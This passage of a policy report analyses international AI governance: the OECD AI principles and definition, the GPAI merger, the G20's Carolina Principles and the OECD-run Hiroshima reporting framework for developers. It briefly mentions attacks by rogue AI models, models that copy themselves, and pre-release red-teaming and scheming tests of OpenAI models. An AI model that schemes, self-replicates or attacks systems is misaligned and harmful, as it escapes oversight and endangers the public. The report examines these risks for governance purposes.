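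The OECD also sent a questionnaire to government delegates in December 2023. Most of those who replied had found the principles helpful as a basis for national policy. Their main difficulty was turning these broad statements into practical measures. Some questions drew few answers. The principles had 46 adherents at the time, but 17 respondents answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the matching question about its risks.

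The next report on implementation is due by May 2029, five years after the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. The committee can propose changes sooner. If it doesn't, the text could become outdated without anyone formally noticing, because governments would keep adding initiatives to the database. Governments going elsewhere for rules on new systems is a better warning sign. This had already happened by October 2023, when the G7 published its Hiroshima Code.

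### How a definition became law

The definition of an AI system is the part of the Recommendation that has had the clearest legal effect. Since November 2023 it has covered any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", whether or not anyone has stated the system's objectives. Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. The Recommendation adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

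The OECD had used a simpler definition of AI since 2019. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the European Parliament proposed a similar but not identical one. The OECD then revised its definition, expecting the EU to use the new version in the Act, according to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*. The committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023 and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November, six months before the rest of the revision. It still resembled the Parliament's proposal, but added references to inference, input, content and adaptiveness.

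The OECD added the word "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. It replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international texts. It also dropped a phrase about systems that "operate with varying levels" of autonomy, because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time.

In April 2024 the OECD told its Council that both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had adopted the updated definition. The convention follows the OECD text almost word for word. The Act moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence and still describes systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, wording the OECD had just changed. Influence ran in both directions, since the OECD's wording entered European law partly because the OECD had adjusted it in time and with that law in mind.

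A shared definition leaves some borderline cases open. The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum in March 2024, and the European Commission's later guidelines on the Act's definition cite it.

Obligations have not spread in the same way as definitions. A definition imposes no burden until a legislature attaches a rule to it, and each legislature can attach a different rule, so governments can share a definition without agreeing on how strictly to regulate. Companies that sell in several markets also benefit, because they can use the same test in each to decide whether a product counts as AI. An obligation is harder to copy because companies have to pay to comply with it, a public authority has to enforce it, and it has to fit the country's existing laws and courts.

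Fritz and Giardini (2024) compared 11 sets of AI rules from different countries and found that governments prioritize different OECD principles. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that 744 requirements, over half of its total, concerned either compliance and transparency or design and testing. Governments combine requirements from several policy areas to put a single principle into practice. Two countries can therefore both follow the transparency principle and still require different things of a company.

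The definition was also easy to adopt because it is broad. But it covers spam filters as well as the most capable models, so it cannot be used to single out advanced AI. The EU had to create a separate category for general-purpose models in its AI Act.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments and experts together to turn research on AI into policy. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it in June 2020 as a body separate from the OECD, which hosted its secretariat. The United States dropped its opposition partly because it saw the partnership as a way to limit China's influence.

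In 2024 GPAI's members asked the secretariat for a plan to combine their work with the OECD's. GPAI's governing board approved the plan on 26 June (GPAI, 2024), and the OECD announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi the following week (OECD, 2024). The merger removed one of the overlaps for which people criticise a decentralised regime.

The merged partnership started with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The EU also takes part. Fifteen of the G20's 19 member countries belong to the partnership, four more than belong to the OECD. China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are not in the partnership.

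The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes how ministers set the general direction of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), while a plenary that meets twice a year approves its work programme and admits new members. More than 500 experts advise the partnership, and centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo help to test and expand its projects. All member countries participate on an equal footing, so India, which has no vote in the OECD Council, has the same standing in GPAI as France.

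A country that wants to join must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay €20,000 a year, a trivial sum for most governments. The main obstacle is that existing members decide by consensus, so the United States or any other member could keep China out even if China adhered to the Recommendation. India, Senegal and Serbia had not adhered by the end of 2023, but as existing members they kept their seats in the merger.

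Ministers praised the merged partnership in February 2026 for linking research with policy, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council meeting co-chairs summary statement 2026* (2026). This is the members' view of their own work. A stricter test would be whether national policies changed because of something the partnership produced.

### Guidance for companies and governments

The Recommendation leaves companies to work out for themselves what the principles require. On 19 February 2026 the OECD published more detailed advice, as Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, reports. Due diligence here means the process by which a company looks for harm that its business may cause and deals with it. The OECD sets out six steps:

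1. Make responsible conduct part of company policy and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others to provide one, where appropriate.

For each step, the guidance gives practical examples and points to matching provisions in other frameworks for managing AI risk, so a company that already follows one of those frameworks can see what it still has to do. The OECD thinks the other frameworks are weakest on consulting the people affected and on remedying harm.

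The guidance is voluntary, and critics find it incomplete. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had campaigned for a stronger text, calls it useful in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* but objects that it omits many of the risks to people and the environment. A company that relies on the guidance's examples may therefore overlook risks they do not mention. The OECD planned an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies compare the guidance with national rules, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

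The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit is meant to help governments turn the principles into national policy. It addresses the complaint that adherents made most often in 2023.

### Whether the regime gravitates around the OECD

One view, put forward in 2021, is that the regime complex is fragmented but centers on the OECD. On this view, the OECD could not regulate anyone, but it could set norms and had expertise that other bodies relied on. The G20 had drawn its AI principles from the OECD's, and GPAI had placed its secretariat there. Binding international rules on AI in general seemed a long way off.

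Several later developments support this view. European law now contains the OECD's definition, and GPAI has become part of the OECD, which used to host it. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework and tracks AI incidents. A 2023 external evaluation, which the OECD quotes, found that its non-binding standards were highly regarded, though the finding concerned its standards in general, not only those on AI.

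The Council of Europe's convention fits the argument less well. It is a binding treaty and came sooner than expected, but governments negotiated its obligations at the Council of Europe rather than the OECD. The OECD supplied its definition of AI. Brookings still described the regime as fragmented in July 2026.

China's absence is a larger problem. It accepted related principles through the G20, but it has neither adhered to the OECD Recommendation nor joined GPAI, so it has no part in the reviews of implementation. If WAICO becomes a working organisation, China will have less reason to adhere to the Recommendation or join GPAI.

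American priorities have also shifted. The United States belongs to the OECD and GPAI, and its national standards institute has used the OECD's system for classifying AI, but it has pursued its own recent initiatives elsewhere. It created Pax Silica to deal with supply chains and used its G20 presidency to negotiate the Carolina Principles. The OECD normally acts by mutual agreement, so it can do little on advanced AI without support from the United States, where the leading developers are based.

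The Recommendation also has few provisions on advanced AI. It sets no capability threshold above which models need extra precautions, and it does not specifically ask frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release. In the 2023 questionnaire, some adherents wanted the OECD to assess whether the principles suited frontier models, and one called for additional standards and ways of checking such systems. The revision did little to meet these requests, apart from the passage on overriding and shutting down systems.

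The OECD is therefore a centre for principles and definitions, but much less for rules on the most capable systems. It could do more without reopening the Recommendation, which already instructs the Digital Policy Committee to develop further practical guidance. The OECD (2026) issued its due diligence guidance with the approval of two committees, and it could issue guidance for frontier developers in the same way. That guidance would still need the support of American officials, and companies would be free to ignore it.

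## Winning political agreement in the G20

When G20 leaders endorse an OECD text on AI, it gains the political backing of China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. The endorsement commits those governments politically, even if their officials had little part in the drafting.

### From the OECD to Osaka

The G20 took up the OECD's AI Principles within three weeks of their adoption in May 2019. On 9 June, G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy published the G20 AI Principles under the same five headings, and leaders endorsed them at the Osaka summit at the end of the month. Raina and Batra's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, recounts this history. Japan, which chaired the G20 that year, had already helped to agree the text as an OECD member before putting it to the G20.

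The G20 version was weaker on governments' own conduct. Ministers supported the five principles for people and companies that build or use AI, but only acknowledged the accompanying guidance for policymakers.

Most G20 countries had already committed to the principles through the OECD. The G20 endorsement was a new commitment for China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Saudi Arabia has since adhered to the OECD Recommendation, so the other five are committed to the principles only through the G20. The G20 endorsement covers the 2019 wording, which does not include the passage on overriding or shutting down harmful systems that the OECD added in 2024.

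### What later presidencies did with AI

Each host has used the principles for its own purposes. The table omits Indonesia's 2022 presidency, for which Raina and Batra record no step on AI.

| Presidency | Main step on AI |
|---|---|
| Japan, 2019 | Endorsement of the G20 AI Principles |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | A collection of national policy examples, and a dialogue on AI in the pandemic |
| Italy, 2021 | Policy examples to help small businesses and start-ups adopt AI |
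| India, 2023 | A promise to cooperate and to discuss international governance further |
| Brazil, 2024 | AI for inclusive development and less inequality, as a theme of the digital economy group |
| South Africa, 2025 | A task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development |
| United States, 2026 | The Carolina Principles |

India's summit in New Delhi produced the widest set of promises. Leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles and listed concerns such as safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that would take account of the risks. Governments that wanted stricter rules and those that wanted lighter ones could both cite these promises.

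Brazil and South Africa put more weight on development and on who benefits from AI. The South African task force gave AI more prominence than it had as one of several subjects in the digital economy group. But a task force belongs to the presidency that creates it, so the next host, the United States, had to decide whether to continue the work.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Donald Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 partly because of his aversion to multilateral institutions, and his administration had already rejected important agreements during South Africa's G20 presidency. The task force's findings therefore had little chance of support from the United States, where most of the leading frontier developers are based.

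### How the American presidency reset the agenda

On 1 December 2025, the day the United States took the G20 chair, the State Department promised to return the group to its "core mission" of economic growth, in a statement quoted in Global Summitry Project's *Something of a Contradiction* (2026). A Treasury spokesman had called a "back-to-basics approach" long overdue, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

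The hosts cut the working groups to four: Growth and Deregulation, Energy Abundance, Innovation, and Trade. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* gives the earlier number as 16 in one place and counts 22 under Brazil in another, so the size of the cut is unclear. Climate finance and inequality came off the agenda, while AI became the leading subject of one of the four groups. But the purpose of the AI discussion changed from sharing the technology's benefits and limiting its risks to speeding up its use.

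The United States also invited every member except South Africa to the first meeting of leaders' representatives in December 2025 and removed the Johannesburg declaration from the G20 website, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *U.S. Takes G20 Helm, Bars South Africa From First 2026 Meetings*. The previous, current and next hosts normally work together as a "troika" to keep some continuity between presidencies. As the previous host, South Africa was the member best placed to hand over the work on AI.

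One delegate told the Taipei Times that countries could "lay low" during the United States' year as G20 chair and resume their work afterwards. That may be good enough for subjects that change slowly, but it is a poor plan for advanced AI because developers release new models every few months. Some researchers want the G20 to create a coordinating committee on AI, which would face the same problem whenever the chair changed unless it had its own staff and a mandate lasting several years.

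### What the Carolina Principles contain

Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, hosted by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. The G20 (2026) published a joint statement with six "pillars", which range from AI in public services to supply chains. It also published objectives on AI skills, which companies and universities can support through a voluntary compact (G20, 2026).

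The third text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* from the G20, has a preamble and 24 aims. Its three parts cover, in order, the stages of a technology from the laboratory to everyday use.

| Part | Number of aims | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and development | 7 | Fund basic research, attract private money, simplify grants, bring publicly funded work to market, share what failed projects learned |
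| Validation and commercialisation | 8 | Allow supervised trials with exemptions from some rules, speed up permits for pilot projects, use public purchasing to create early markets |
| Adoption | 9 | Apply existing sector rules, limit new rules to gaps, support flexible standards, train workers, cooperate voluntarily |

The third part matters most for regulation. Governments aim to start with the rules they already have for each sector, because that sector's authorities have expertise and enforcement powers. A system that reads medical scans, for example, would come under the rules for medical devices. Governments should write new rules only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and those rules should not duplicate existing protections. Where existing law does not fit well, regulators should have some flexibility, but they should then give companies a clear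 and stable path to follow.

Another aim is for governments to consider the downsides of delaying or forgoing a technology. This is reasonable, since slow approval can deprive patients of a useful treatment. But no aim covers the downsides of adopting a technology too early.

This approach suits specialised products better than advanced AI. One general-purpose model may serve hospitals, banks and software companies. Each regulator sees how its own sector uses the model, and perhaps none examines the model itself. Some harm can also occur before any sector uses a model, for instance while the developer is testing it.

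The aim on novel gaps offers a way round this problem. A government could argue that dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models are a novel consideration that existing law fails to cover. The Carolina Principles provide no procedure for deciding whether a gap exists, so each government can decide for itself. Governments could therefore cite the same sentence to justify either having or not having a new law on frontier developers.

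Ministers made this freedom explicit in the preamble, where they asked each government to make its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", though governments may still take part in international discussions. The ministers repeated this sentence in the joint statement. The sentence gives international bodies a modest role, although other aims support international technical standards and voluntary cooperation.

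The sovereignty sentence probably made agreement easier, because each large power had something to protect. The EU could keep its AI Act, China could keep its state controls, and the United States could keep its freedom to act alone. The United States used that freedom in June 2026, when it temporarily blocked foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic, including access by close allies in Europe.

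The OECD had a much smaller part in this than in 2019. The negotiation started from an American text, and neither the Carolina Principles nor the joint statement mentions the OECD. The G20 can therefore agree on principles without the OECD, but it then has no outside organisation to maintain the text or collect information on what governments do with it.

### The reported advice against new regulators

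Just before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official announced that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). After the meeting, several outlets reported that the United States had succeeded. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, states that the Carolina Principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) gives the same account in Greek.

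The published text has no such clause. Its 24 aims concern rules, not the bodies that apply them, so a government could follow them all and still create an AI agency, for example to help sector regulators apply existing law. The press reports have some basis, because the preference for existing sector rules makes a new general regulator harder to justify. But they present a preference about legislation as advice about institutions that ministers did not adopt.

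The difference could mean that other governments refused the clause, or that reporters relied on the position the White House had announced beforehand or on what American officials told them afterwards. Either way, a minister who opposes a new AI regulator can cite the aims about existing law and duplication, but cannot truthfully claim that the G20 has advised against new regulators.

### American, European and Chinese readings

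American officials presented the agreement as a success for growth. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) summarises the Carolina Principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen the path to market and enable trusted adoption. Lutnick called the meeting a "historic moment of unity" that would give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest. Neither the department's summary nor the text of the principles mentions new regulators.

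The European Commission accepted the text, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, warned about recent attacks by rogue AI models even as she supported innovation. The Star reported that she wanted governments to prepare for such risks together and acknowledged that so many countries would not easily agree. The EU can defend its AI Act under the Carolina Principles by arguing that the Act deals with novel problems. The United States, which has used tariffs to press the EU to relax its digital rules, is unlikely to accept that argument.

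China's public account of the meeting emphasised a different goal. Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, called for a fair global system of AI governance with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting AI standards, whereas the Carolina Principles favour voluntary standards led by industry and give the UN no role. He also presented open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between countries. The Chinese report mentions the joint statement but not the Carolina Principles by name.

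These accounts are compatible with the text because it leaves the main disagreements open. The United States can emphasise the limits on new rules, the EU the exception for gaps, and China the sovereignty of each state. Among the other members, Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would try to balance innovation and public safety, according to Stan. NDTV Profit expects India to seek a middle position at the Miami summit and to press for wider access to computing power and models.

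It is also unclear whether the whole G20 agreed. Lutnick announced that all the members had endorsed the Carolina Principles, and InfoCom put the number at 20, but the G20 has 21 members, counting both the EU and the African Union. In the text, the ministers described themselves more narrowly, as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". If the hosts excluded South Africa from this meeting, as they did from others, one full member had no chance to object.

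### What the text leaves out about severe risks

The Carolina Principles do not mention AI by name or use the word "safety". They mention risk four times, in connection with supervised trials, sector rules and standards. None of their aims deals with attacks by AI systems, AI help with making weapons, or humans losing control of AI. Ministers set no capability threshold above which extra precautions would apply, and did not ask developers to test models before release or report serious incidents.

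The text covers all emerging technologies, and one defence of its silence is that it has to be general. But the joint statement deals with AI at length and is hardly more specific about danger. In the statement, ministers mention protecting people from risks but name none. They also affirm that consumers will determine, through free competition, which AI models best meet their needs.

Competition can work when the buyer bears the consequences of a bad choice. A company can compare how well two models write software and switch suppliers if it is disappointed. It has less reason to worry about harm to other people, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital may never have chosen a model. Economists call such harm an externality, and it is a standard reason for governments to regulate.

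The G20 AI Principles of 2019, which leaders reaffirmed in New Delhi, include one on "robustness, security and safety". At Chapel Hill, ministers left safety out and only acknowledged those principles as part of the G20's earlier work. The earlier commitment still stands, but the two texts together give governments little guidance on how to balance safety against the faster adoption that the newer one favours.

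The omission came despite warnings. According to Stan, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers in the same week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. At Chapel Hill, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, urging governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, with companies responsible for developing the technology safely.

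Huang's advice avoids rules aimed at problems that never occur, but some harms may be too large to wait for. The advice also depends on companies being able to control their own systems, and the attacks Virkkunen mentioned are evidence that they cannot always do this.

The United States and China have meanwhile discussed some of these dangers. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI). Chinese state media reported that Xi also wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to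 Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

In direct talks, two governments can discuss military matters that they would not raise in front of the other 19 G20 members. But those members have no say in the result, and if the understanding is unwritten, they have no text to check. A G20 text on severe risks could involve them, but it would need American support, and Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

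### Whether G20 commitments bind

G20 commitments have no legal force. The G20 Research Group tries to measure whether governments keep them anyway, by selecting commitments from each summit and scoring every member's performance. Its assessment of the 2023 New Delhi summit covered nine commitments, including the leaders' promise to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance".

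Each member could receive one of three scores:

- +1 for action to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governance
- 0 for action on cooperation but not on governance discussions
- −1 for action on neither.

The group then averaged the scores of 19 countries and the EU. It also converted the average to a percentage, which works out as:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

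Raina and Batra's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), which covers the period to 19 May 2024, gave 18 members +1 and Argentina and Mexico 0, for an average of +0.90, or 95 per cent. In the final report, which runs to 10 October 2024, all 20 scored +1, or 100 per cent. The percentages look more generous than the underlying scores, since the result would still have been 50 per cent if every member had done only half of what it promised.

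Governments did not have to do much to earn full marks. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development by consensus. The assessors counted agreement to this resolution as strong action to promote cooperation. Any UN member could have earned the same credit by not objecting. For the governance half of the promise, the interim report gave credit for activities such as these:

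- Russia held talks with other governments and signed a memorandum with Iran on research into AI ethics.
- Saudi Arabia held workshops on AI ethics for regional organisations and proposed a governance initiative.
- South Africa hosted an intergovernmental conference on AI.
- Türkiye held a digital dialogue with the United States in which AI was one of four main subjects.

These activities may have been worthwhile, but none required a government to change its rules or accept an outside check. The assessors applied their method correctly. Under their definitions, "promote" can mean supporting an existing effort, and even a verbal affirmation can count as cooperation. The leaders kept their promise to talk and work together, but they had not promised any result that the assessors could measure.

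Argentina's higher final score shows another limitation. The evidence added in the final report includes that Argentina joined a group of countries supporting the G7's Hiroshima process on 2 May 2024 and took part in adopting the Council of Europe's AI convention on 17 May. Both events fell within the period of the interim report, so the higher score may partly reflect fuller records and not only what Argentina did later.

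The scores also cannot show that the promise caused anything. Most large governments were already discussing AI in 2023 and 2024, at the UN, the OECD and the Bletchley Park summit. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare what G20 members did with what they would have done without the New Delhi declaration, or at least with what similar countries outside the group did.

The Carolina Principles would probably score well under the same method. Each of the three parts begins with "We aim to", and many aims apply only "where appropriate". A country that already regulates medicines, cars and banks could, without changing anything, show that it applies sector rules to new technology. The joint statement is slightly more concrete on AI in public services, where ministers aim to run pilot projects and measure the results, but it sets no dates. If each member committed to publishing its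 pilot results by the end of 2027, it would be easy to see whether any government had failed to do so.

A non-binding text can still have some influence. Stan argues that national governments cite G20 language when they act at home, and that an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech. The 2019 principles give this view limited support. Ministers still referred to them seven years later, under an American government with very different priorities. But a reference in a communiqué is easy to make, and it shows only that nobody wanted to disown the principles.

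### What is pending in Miami

The leaders had not considered the Carolina Principles as of 4 December 2026. The hosts intend to present them for formal adoption at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December, according to The Star. Delegations from 34 countries, including guests, are due to attend, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026).

Russia's ambassador for the G20, Marat Berdyev, confirmed in RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) that negotiators still disagree about parts of the summit declaration. One dispute concerns American proposals to change world trade rules, which other members see as an attempt to legitimise Trump's tariffs. The final round of consultations is due on 11 and 12 December, according to Oskolkova's *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (2026). Neither report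 identifies AI as a point of dispute.

The Carolina Principles could still lose the leaders' endorsement over a disagreement on another subject if that endorsement depends on the declaration as a whole. The foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta ended on 31 October without a joint text, and the United States issued a statement in its own name, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article produced by an automated newsroom system. A similar outcome in Miami would leave the Carolina Principles as an agreement among ministers, without the leaders' endorsement that the 2019 principles received.

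Adopting the Carolina Principles would raise their political standing but would not make them binding or add a way to check compliance. The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in 2027 and could build on the principles, return to the safety language of the earlier texts, or give AI less attention.

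## Getting developers to report what they do

Nobody at the G20 has the job of checking what governments do with the Carolina Principles. The G7 has no staff for such work either, so after writing its own text, the Hiroshima Code, in 2023, it asked the OECD to collect public reports from the organisations that apply the code. This is the clearest working division of labour in the regime, although developers can choose not to take part.

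### The code's eleven actions

The G7 started work on the code at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, after generative AI had spread rapidly, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). (HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process.) The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
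2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Tell the public what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information on incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect systems against theft and attack, including by insiders.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
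8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is more specific about severe risks than either the OECD AI Principles or the Carolina Principles. Under the first action, the G7 asks developers to consider whether a system could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or copy itself. It also asks that independent outsiders take part in testing. But the code sets no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back, so two companies could both follow it and make opposite decisions about similar models.

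### How the reporting works

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from outside experts and tested it from July to September with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025.

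The procedure has five steps, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*:

1. An organisation establishes that it is eligible. It must have its base in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI.
2. It answers every question and declares that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
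3. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It may ask for supporting information that it does not publish.
4. The OECD publishes the whole report on its website and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand".
5. The organisation reports again within 12 months. The OECD may ask for additional information in the meantime.

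China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers could not report even if they wanted to.

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. It can remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but its staff do not look for such discrepancies, so a journalist, a customer or a former employee would have to find them. The listing is not an endorsement or a certificate that the organisation follows the code. A government that treated the listing as either, for instance when buying software, would be relying on the company's own word.

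The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The table, based on the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, matches them to the actions in the code.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risk | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risk and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
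| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The OECD's 39 questions cover all 11 actions, but none mentions the severe dangers that the G7 named, such as weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The OECD instead asked how each organisation classifies "different types of risks". A developer could discuss biological weapons in reply, but could also answer in full without mentioning them.

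### Who has reported and who has not

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025 and had published another 35 in 2026 by 30 November, according to its online list. Sixteen of the 25 organisations in the first round reported again in 2026. That is a respectable share for a voluntary exercise, but the annual deadline evidently puts little pressure on organisations to report.

The table shows where some of the best-known developers of general-purpose models stood on 30 November 2026.

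| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |
| Companies based in China | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The absence of Meta and xAI matters more than the overall number of reports, because both develop advanced models and are eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations that had advised on the framework's development had reported by the end of the first round.

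### What the first reports contained

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of 20 reports. Some OECD web pages give the number as 25, but the other five reports arrived after May 2025, the last in late December.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that large technology firms had the most advanced methods and paid the most attention to risks to society as a whole. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but apart from some large firms, few used watermarks or similar technical markers. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mainly put the information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read.

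The OECD also found that investment in AI safety was growing. A single round of reports is not enough to support that finding, because there were no earlier answers to compare them with and organisations were describing their own efforts.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, and few gave figures such as error rates. Companies under heavy public scrutiny could have gone into the most detail, but they sometimes gave less and referred readers to their own publications.

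Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed ranking the reports because it could penalise honesty. A company that admitted a weakness might indeed rank below one that concealed it. But if nobody can tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company gains little from reporting. The OECD could avoid both problems by comparing facts without scoring them, such as which developers gave outside testers access before their latest release.

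Reporting may also be useful inside an organisation. Several participants found that it clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Companies can gain these benefits even if no outsider reads the report, though they are probably greatest where risk management was already weak.

### A close look at one answer

One question in the first version was about the tests an organisation uses to decide whether a model is fit to leave development. These include red-teaming, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously or break its rules. The replies to this question should be among the most useful to anyone worried about advanced AI.

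OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in five paragraphs how the company tests its models. OpenAI uses both people and automated methods for red-teaming, and draws on a network of outside experts. Before releasing GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to various versions over several months. It has also worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested o1 for scheming, and METR tested how well it could act autonomously and carry out AI research.

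Readers can check part of this, because OpenAI linked to the documents it had published with both models and named testers who could object in public if it had misdescribed their work. It is reasonable to conclude that outsiders examined both models before release, and that some looked for dangerous capabilities, not just offensive language.

The answer supports few conclusions beyond that. GPT-4o was eleven months old when OpenAI filed the report, and a developer that gave outsiders months with one model may give them days with the next. OpenAI reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", so testers may have found something in a model even if OpenAI publishes no findings for it. The answer also gives no example of a test result that delayed or changed a release. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI said it will not release a model with a "High" capability rating without sufficient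 safeguards, but it did not say what test result would lead to that rating.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the company's website. It answers most of the other questions in the same way. One version of that website text lists techniques that Anthropic "may employ", including red-teaming and regular evaluations, so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn which ones it used on a particular model. Anthropic can also revise the page at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later may find a different answer from the one given in 2025, and the link would still pass the OECD's check.

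The difference in length between the two replies is poor evidence of which company tests more thoroughly. Anthropic had published a long technical document on its latest model and linked to it in another answer. Both replies suit the OECD's question, which was about general methods rather than results. The OECD would get stronger evidence by asking each developer to name its most capable model, give the dates of outside tests and describe one decision that the results changed.

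### Breadth or depth in version 2.0

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can now each focus on the questions relevant to their role. The questionnaire is simpler and more structured, and it takes account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part.

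More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch. By 30 November, 21 of the 56 on the OECD's list had reported. The OECD will include submissions received by 1 September in its next review. It published 31 reports on 2 October, while the four it published in November probably came too late for that review.

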